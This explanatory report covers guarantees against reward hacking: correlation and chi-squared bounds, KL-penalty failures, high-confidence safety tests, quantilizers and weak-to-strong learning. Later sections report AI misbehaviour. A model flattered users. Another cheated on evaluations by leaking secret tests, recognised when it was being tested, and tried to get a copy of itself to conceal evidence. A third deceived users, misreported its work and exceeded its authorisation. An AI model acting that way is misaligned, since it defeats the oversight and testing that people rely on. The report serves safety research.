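Both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the baseline. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the variance of the importance weights under the baseline. It is 1 if the new policy keeps only half of the baseline's answers and doubles their probabilities, and 4 if it keeps only a fifth and multiplies their probabilities by five.

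With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33 standard deviations. With the same r and proxy gain but χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.6)/0.6, or −1, so the new policy could be up to one standard deviation worse than the baseline.

To prove this, let p and t be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline. Then d = p − rt also has mean 0 under the baseline, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

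Under the new policy, the average of d equals the baseline's average of (w − 1) × d, where w is the importance weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of d, so

proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √χ² × √(1 − r²)

Rearranging this gives the theorem.

A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². The bound therefore cannot exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. For χ² = 1, this maximum is 0.15 at r = 0.3, 0.33 at r = 0.6 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. The example with a guaranteed gain of 0.33 reaches the maximum for its correlation and divergence.

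### A tighter bound

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same assumption and prove a stronger result:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

The true reward has one part that follows the proxy and another that is uncorrelated with it. Some of the policy's departure from the baseline raises the proxy, and only the rest of the departure can lower the uncorrelated part. The older bound treats the whole departure as potentially harmful.

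Suppose the helpline company starts answering written questions with a language model. Customers rate half of the baseline's answers as good, and half of all its answers solve the problem. The rating matches whether the answer solves the problem 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6. 10% of all answers are rated good but don't solve the problem.

The table shows two new policies that give only answers with good ratings. Policy A gives them in the same proportions as the baseline. Policy B gives pleasing but useless answers 69% of the time. The baseline solves 50% of problems.

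| Policy | Good ratings | χ² | Minimum solve rate, Laidlaw and colleagues | Minimum solve rate, Liu and colleagues | Actual solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 4 | 0% | 11% | 31% |

The two policies can be told apart by their divergence but not by their ratings, and both would pass a high-confidence test on the ratings. For policy A, the newer bound equals the actual result.

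The newer bound is never lower than the older one, but both are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². The newer bound therefore certifies larger gains without certifying any additional policies as improvements.

### How far can the policy move?

These bounds guarantee improvement only for small changes to the baseline. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's baseline probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For this policy, if the baseline's scores are normally distributed and r is 0.6, both bounds turn negative once the proxy gain passes about 0.91 standard deviations. The newer bound is highest at a proxy gain of about 0.5, where it certifies a true gain of 0.15. If the true reward is a multiple of the proxy plus independent noise, the actual gain at that point is 0.3, and it keeps growing as the policy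 moves further from the baseline.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a lower bound above zero. In such a problem, a user who insists on a certificate has to keep the baseline.

The theorem requires that the new policy never does anything the baseline would never do. Language models usually meet this condition formally, because they give every possible text some tiny probability. But if a policy often produces a text the baseline almost never writes, its χ² is enormous, so the bound is also useless for that policy.

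The user also needs to know r. The helpline could estimate it by following up on 400 of the baseline's answers to check whether each one solved the problem. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.66, which is accurate enough. But many uses of a chat assistant have no such check, and more comparisons can't correct an error that most human judges share. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. In their language-model test this was 0.4, but that doesn't show that the true correlation was at least 0.4.

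### Tests with a larger model as the judge

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties on a language model. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the "true" reward. The figures are medians over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Policy | "True" reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | 9.16 |
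| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the 0.27 standard deviation across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. The researchers also used the "true" reward to choose the penalty strengths, which a real developer can't do. The larger model was also only a proxy, and the researchers didn't use it for training because they found that a policy could hack it too.

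Liu and colleagues trained policies against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the older method, in language-model training and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. This result was likely, since their method maximises worst-case return. On the "true" reward, their policies were only competitive with the others.

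The choice of penalty matters more when a task takes many steps. RLHF normally penalises changes in the probabilities of actions, while the theorem for longer tasks concerns changes in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action. A slight change in an insulin pump's doses can, over many hours, push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. In the insulin pump simulation, a KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly below the baseline's −72,600, while a chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions gave −47,600. Penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits for a single answer to a prompt, but not for an assistant that uses tools over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true gain in general.

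### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper shows that the KL penalty's effect depends on how common extreme errors are in the proxy reward. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

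Suppose the share of baseline answers that score above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A new policy could behave like the baseline 99.9% of the time and give one of these extreme answers the other 0.1%. This raises the average score by about 1.5, but the KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.013. If the policy instead gives an answer that scores above a million once in a million times, the gain stays the same and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003.

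For any heavy-tailed score, there is provably a policy whose average score is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the baseline is as close to zero as one likes. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the answers that receive them need not be good. As long as true quality is not heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't be much better than the baseline, however high its average score.

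With lighter tails, the trick fails. If the share of answers with reward above t is e^−t, a policy that gives answers with reward above 1,000 one time in a thousand raises average reward by about 1, but its KL divergence is 0.99. Choosing more extreme answers doesn't reduce the divergence.

A chi-squared (χ²) penalty would detect the policy in the heavy-tailed example. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the importance weights, whereas χ² grows with their square. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 has a χ² of about 1,000, and the one whose target is a million has a χ² of about a million. At r = 0.6, the correlation bounds for both would be far below zero. This protection requires the scores to have finite variance, because the correlation is otherwise undefined.

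Light tails alone don't make the proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and the proxy's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, then true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They also show that this result can fail without independence. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes large random errors on average ones. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to average answers whose errors raised their scores. Selecting for ever higher scores brings true quality back to the average, even though the errors have light tails and cancel out at every level of quality.

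One test of which case applies in practice used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The best text found in a search for unusually high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

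The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also reported contrary evidence in 2023, finding that heavy optimisation against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

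### High-confidence limits on harm

Chittepu and colleagues applied the split-sample test of high-confidence policy improvement to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses separate sets of human comparisons to learn a reward model, which measures helpfulness, and a *cost model*, which measures harmfulness. The algorithm trains a candidate to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold τ by a safety margin. It then tests the candidate's average cost on held-out prompts, and the developer can keep the baseline if the candidate fails.

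The test is a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. The proof also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, although the paper notes that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

They ran three kinds of test:

- With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, δ = 0.1 and resampled datasets of 1,000 examples, they repeated the whole procedure 30 times. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all were safe according to the cost model on a large separate dataset.
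- With a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 examples for the safety test, they tried five thresholds from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no final test, missed the two strictest.
- GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than the baseline's in 85 cases and more harmful in 7. Against Safe RLHF, the figures were 46 and 29.

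Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% (at 95% confidence), just under the permitted 10%. But since every candidate was safe and passed, the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. The cost model also judged the results in the first two tests, so those tests could not reveal the model's errors. Only the GPT-4 comparison used a different judge, and GPT-4 is also a proxy.

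Human comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 points to every cost would fit the same choices equally well. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so an average cost of 0 has no fixed meaning as a threshold. A limit on the difference in cost between the candidate and the baseline, tested on the same prompts, suits learned rewards better than an absolute limit because any constant added to both costs cancels.

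HC-RLHF can approve or reject a model, but it can't make an unsafe one usable. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method that makes an unsafe model usable by discarding some of its outputs and drawing new ones until the expected risk is within a limit. This lets a developer deploy a model that someone else trained. However, the guarantee covers only the average risk, whereas a high-confidence test also bounds the chance of deploying a model that exceeds the limit.

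### Allowing for uncertainty in the learned reward

A single reward model doesn't show where its scores are unreliable. One remedy is to keep many reward functions that fit the comparisons and judge a policy by how it does across all of them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this for Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained a network to extract features from the screen, then held those features fixed and varied only each feature's weight in the reward. This let them draw 100,000 plausible reward functions in five minutes on a laptop.

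The researchers used 100,000 reward functions to compute a lower confidence bound on each policy's true performance. If a policy exploits an error in one reward function, it will probably score badly under others, which lowers its bound. The researchers report evidence that the bound helps detect reward hacking. However, all the reward functions share the same features, so if people care about something those features leave out, none of the functions will account for it.

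Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply worst-case reasoning to language models in *LatentCP-DPO*. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They train a first policy on some of the comparisons and use others to measure how well it predicts people's choices. From this they derive a set of plausible reward differences for each prompt, then train the final policy for the worst case within those sets.

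The sets miss the true reward differences with probability at most α × (1 + Δ/γ), where the user chooses α and γ, and Δ measures how far people's real choices depart from the assumed preference model. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a perfect preference model, the limit is 10%. If the model's choice probabilities are off by five percentage points on average, the limit doubles to 20%. The user doesn't know Δ, so they can't calculate the actual limit.

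The paper also proves that the worst-case sets can introduce a bias that remains no matter how many unlabelled prompts the developer adds. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method predicted people's preferences correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. Its main advantage was that it reached the same coverage with sets of possible rankings that were 2.8% smaller.

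### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

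The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the company compared the new model with the old one in offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and in A/B tests, where a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

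The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI did not use a safe policy improvement certificate, so the case doesn't count against any of the theorems. But an A/B test compares a new model directly with the baseline on real users, which avoids most of the statistical difficulties of learning from a log. More users or a stricter δ would only have made the company more certain that people liked the new answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

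The case resembles policy B in the helpline example, where ratings rise while the answers get worse. OpenAI published neither the correlation between ratings and answer quality nor the new model's divergence from the old one, so we can't tell whether the correlation bound would have given a warning. The company thinks the problem came from the combination of changes, so testing each change separately could not have revealed it.

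OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. Such a veto has no stated probability of failure, but in April 2025 the testers' impressions were the only pre-release evidence of the problem.

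## Could guarantees relative to a baseline extend to systems that outperform humans?

OpenAI's testers could at least read GPT-4o's answers and sense that something was wrong. If a system does better work than any person, human judgement becomes a less reliable check, and no expert can demonstrate the right behaviour. A guarantee relative to a baseline might avoid this problem, because it only requires a comparison with something that already exists.

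### The baseline can be another machine

The baseline in the inequality V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ doesn't have to be human. A developer can compare each release with the one before it, so the guaranteed minimum rises with every real improvement, provided that the permitted losses (ζ) don't add up over many rounds.

Chess shows how a guarantee relative to a baseline can work far above human level. Suppose a new chess program plays 1,000 games against the old one and wins 550, with no draws. A 95% lower bound on its win rate is 52.4%, so the developer can be confident that the new program is stronger, although no person could beat either program or explain most of their moves.

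A machine is also an easier baseline to work with than a person. A program can output the action probabilities that SPIBB and HCPI need, and ARMOR can query it about any state. A new network can start as an exact copy of its predecessor.

A system that learns from human data can do better than any of the people who produced the data if it recombines good steps from their work.

But chess is a favourable case, because the rules determine who won and losing a game harms nobody. For tasks without these advantages, researchers have proved other relative guarantees, under which a system limits harm that the score leaves out, avoids events that have never happened before, or improves on a supervisor who makes mistakes.

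### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The program is scored only on the money it makes, so its best-scoring strategy may do great harm.

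A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Actions outside that fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities are divided by q so that they add up to 1. For every action a, therefore,

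P(a | quantilizer) ≤ P(a | base) / q

Multiplying both sides by each action's harm and summing over all actions gives the guarantee that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. For q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times.

Suppose one in 100,000 replies from the helpline's staff reveals another customer's data, and each leak costs the company £10,000, an average of 10p per reply. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the 1% of staff replies with the highest predicted customer ratings. In the worst case, that 1% contains all the leaking replies, so the quantilizer leaks data once in 1,000 replies, costing an average of £10 per reply. A program that always chose the highest-rated reply could leak data every time, costing £10,000 per reply. The quantilizer's £10 limit holds even if nobody knows which replies are harmful.

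However, this guarantee is much weaker than a promise to be no worse than the baseline. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem as

true performance ≥ average score − k/q

where k is the average harm that the score misses under the base distribution. The base itself achieves its own average score minus k. To be sure of doing better than the base, the quantilizer must therefore raise the score by more than k × (1/q − 1), or 99k for q = 0.01. In the helpline example, its replies would have to be worth at least £9.90 more each than the staff's.

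Carey also restates a proof that no strategy with the same maximum increase in any action's probability, a factor of 1/q, can have a better guarantee. If a strategy takes an action that the base would never take, there is no limit on the possible harm. As with the untried action in the two-world example, a gain from entirely new behaviour can't be certified.

### The price of greater capability

The baseline succeeds once in 1,024 episodes of the earlier ten-step task and about once in a million episodes of the twenty-step version. The table shows what a quantilizer would achieve if it treated each whole episode as one action and ranked episodes by success.

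| q | Success rate, ten steps | Success rate, twenty steps | Maximum harm relative to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001% | 10× |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% | 100× |
| 1/1,024 | 100% | 0.1% | 1,024× |
| 1/1,048,576 | 100% | 100% | about 1,000,000× |

Lowering a quantilizer's q raises its success rate and the harm its guarantee permits by the same factor, until success is certain. To do reliably what a person would manage once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of one in a billion, and the guarantee then permits a billion times the harm of ordinary behaviour. This is a serious obstacle for systems meant to far exceed human ability, because the guarantee remains useful only where ordinary behaviour is almost harmless.

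The guarantee is weaker when a program chooses each step separately instead of choosing a whole sequence at once. If it draws from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10¹⁰ relative to the baseline. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The 1/q limit also holds only if the score never leaves out anything good. Suppose half of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1. The average hidden harm is then zero, and so is 1/q times that average. But a 0.5-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful half and do an average harm of 1. The limit could easily fail in this way at the helpline, where staff do many useful things that the ratings don't record, such as noticing that a caller has misunderstood the question.

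Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. The other two tasks were mountain car and a pinball game in which a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task.

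On all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the real goal than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the score. But only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task clearly outperformed plain imitation, and on mountain car and pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden rewards. The tests are weak evidence either way, because each quantilizer result came from only five training runs and the trained networks approximated the ideal quantilizer.

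### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that learns with the help of a mentor. The mentor can be a person or any policy known to be safe, so it could also be a previous system.

The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

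Next, the agent decides whether to let the mentor act. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs. If the value of that policy in that world exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also acts if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually performs at least as well as the mentor's and the chance that the agent asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor, as in an example where the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

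A further theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the helpline's software deleting all customer records. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the records are deleted, after which every reward is zero. As long as the records exist, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that immediately deletes the records has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

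The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to this gloomy model. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, although it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

This addresses a weakness of guarantees about average reward, which can miss a disaster that nobody has recorded. But the argument applies to good events as well. The first cure for a disease is unprecedented too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor. The theorem also covers only first occurrences, so once the mentor has deleted the records, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

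The agent's calculations are impractical unless the set of possible worlds is very simple. The true world must also be in that set. The theorem about matching the mentor applies only in the limit of infinite time, so it doesn't limit how long the agent might do worse. Cohen and Hutter explain that total regret can't be bounded in fully general environments, because a single early action can lead into an inescapable trap.

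### Learning from a weaker supervisor

When a system outperforms people at a task, they may still be able to label examples for it, but some of their labels will be wrong. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies when a strong model can learn from such labels and outperform its supervisor. The researchers set out to explain a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which GPT-4 learned from the labels of the much weaker GPT-2 and did better than GPT-2, but not as well as when it learned from correct labels.

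Their main theorem covers the prediction of numbers:

error of strong model ≤ error of weak model − misfit

Error is the average squared difference from the truth. *Misfit* is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions and the weak model's labels. Since misfit is never negative, the strong model is never worse than its supervisor, which corresponds to ζ = 0. The developer can also measure the guaranteed gain without knowing the correct answers.

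For example, suppose every helpline call takes 10 minutes, but a weak model predicts 14 minutes for morning calls and 8 for afternoon calls. With equal numbers of each, its mean squared error is (16 + 4)/2 = 10. The strong model has learned that the time of day is irrelevant, so it can only give one prediction for all calls. The best fit to the weak labels is 11 minutes, which has a misfit of 9 and a true error of 1. The true error equals the weak model's error minus the misfit, 10 − 9.

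If the weak model had instead predicted 14 minutes for every call, the strong model would have copied it, and both the misfit and the gain would be zero. The theorem therefore gives no improvement when the supervisors' errors follow a pattern that the strong model can reproduce, such as a mistaken belief that most human judges share.

The proof represents each possible set of predictions as a point, and squared error as the squared distance between points. The strong model is the permitted point closest to the weak labels. The proof assumes that the truth is also a permitted point and that the permitted points form a *convex* set, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted points is also permitted. The lines from the strong model to the weak labels and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small permitted step towards the truth would bring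 the model closer to the labels. By Pythagoras' theorem, the weak model's squared distance from the truth is at least the strong model's squared distance from the truth plus its squared distance from the weak labels.

Convexity holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network, but usually not if it adjusts the whole network. Without convexity, the strong model can end up worse than the weak model that supervises it. Suppose the strong model can predict only 10 or 16 minutes, the truth is 10, and the weak model always predicts 13.5. The strong model learns to predict 16 because 16 is closer to 13.5, and its squared error is 36, compared with 12.25 for the weak model.

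A second theorem allows for limited data and for a strong model that can't represent the truth exactly. It adds error terms with unspecified constants, so it doesn't provide a usable certificate. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many examples.

In tests on simulated data, the gain almost equaled the misfit. The theory was less accurate when models predicted how readily real molecules dissolve in fat. With each of eight weak supervisors, the strong model's average error exceeded the first theorem's limit by 0.04 to 0.17, on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The second theorem's extra terms allow for such differences.

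Charikar and colleagues also swapped the two models, so that the better one supplied the labels. The misfit then matched the student's loss instead of its gain. The same happened without a deliberate swap when data for initial training were scarce, because the simpler model had learned more useful features than the complex one. A student's disagreement with its supervisor can therefore mean either improvement or error, and to tell which, a developer must already know which model is better at the task.

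*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and partly relaxes the convexity assumption by combining several strong models, with an error term that disappears as the number of models grows. Both papers concern predictions on a fixed distribution of examples, whereas a system that acts also affects which situations it encounters next.

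### What a human-level floor leaves out

Even a correct certificate that a system performs no worse than people may offer little protection if the system is much more capable than they are. People do limited harm partly because they lack the ability to do more. A log of human work may contain no serious computer break-ins because none of the staff knew how to carry one out, so it provides no evidence about how a system with that ability would behave.

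A guarantee on the average value per reply can still hold when serious mistakes become much more frequent, because a model can send far more replies than human staff. Suppose staff send 1,000 replies a day and make one serious mistake in 100,000 replies, or about one every 100 days. A model with the same error rate that sends 10 million replies a day makes about 100 serious mistakes every day. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so many of them may fail at once, whereas a hundred employees rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

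Using the previous system as the baseline makes the comparison more relevant, because its abilities are closer to the new system's. But if nobody noticed a problem in the previous system, a comparison with it won't reveal whether the new one has the same problem.

### When the result depends on the scoring rule

All these comparisons require measuring performance, which has become difficult for the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) presents GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's new flagship model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

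Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
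| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would raise Sol's estimate more than twentyfold. The same rule might raise the other models' estimates too, but METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. A comparison between Sol and an earlier model could therefore depend on how testers score cheating.

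The limited length of the tasks made this worse. According to Transformer, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Such tasks provide little evidence for distinguishing a 71-hour horizon from a 270-hour one. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This was a relative judgement, so comparison with existing systems remained useful after the direct measurement had failed. But METR gave no failure probability for the judgement, which depended partly on scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR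 says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Three million trials without a failure

For rare disasters, even a perfect scoring rule leaves the problem of sample size. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5% when p is exactly one in a million:

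n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. For a model that answers short questions, three million automated trials may be feasible. If each trial is a task that takes the model ten hours, three million trials would take 30 million hours, or about four months with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Someone must also be able to tell whether each trial failed.

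A comparison with a baseline needs even more data, because the old system's failure rate is also uncertain. Suppose the old and new systems both fail once in a million trials, and the developer wants to show that the new rate is less than twice the old one. With δ = 0.05 and 80% power, this takes about 26 million trials of each system.

A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because at 10 million uses a day it means ten failures a day. If the failure is a catastrophe that can happen only once, a developer can't wait for examples in real use and has to rely on simulations, which may leave out the circumstances that would cause it.

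### Systems that behave differently when tested

These calculations assume that the system behaves the same in tests as in real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested (*evaluation awareness*).

Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but fails in 1% of the tests that it doesn't recognise. Its measured failure rate is 0.1%, but its failure rate in real use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, is 1%. More trials would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. The system could also appear better than the previous one just because it is better at recognising tests.

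METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Sol still cheated fairly openly in the tests, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have detected more dangerous tendencies. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look acceptable, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

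METR also warns that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer problems, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A better safety score than the previous release's could therefore mean either that the model misbehaves less or that it hides misbehaviour better. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

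A capable system can also change the environment it works in. If customers start relying on a model's answers and stop checking them, a mistake that once did little harm can do serious harm. The old log would contain only data from when customers still checked, so a certificate based on it would no longer apply.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

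The finding about deception is a comparison with a baseline, but OpenAI's public explanation of the decision relied mainly on an absolute standard, with the comparison as additional evidence. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, and that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. Neither Rai's article nor NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* gives a threshold, score or confidence level, so it is unclear whether a relative test alone would have stopped the release.

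Whether a test against the model's predecessor would have caught the increase in deception depends on what the test measured. NDTV Profit reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. If a single reward had combined persistence and honesty, a large enough gain in persistence could have outweighed the increase in deception and let the model pass as no worse than its predecessor. A relative test would have to measure persistence and honesty separately.

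Separate comparisons still wouldn't determine what is acceptable. If the previous model exceeded its authorisation in 4% of tasks and the new one did so in 3%, the new model would pass even a relative test that permits no loss. Deciding whether a model that exceeds its authorisation in 3% of tasks should have access to people's files and accounts requires an absolute limit.
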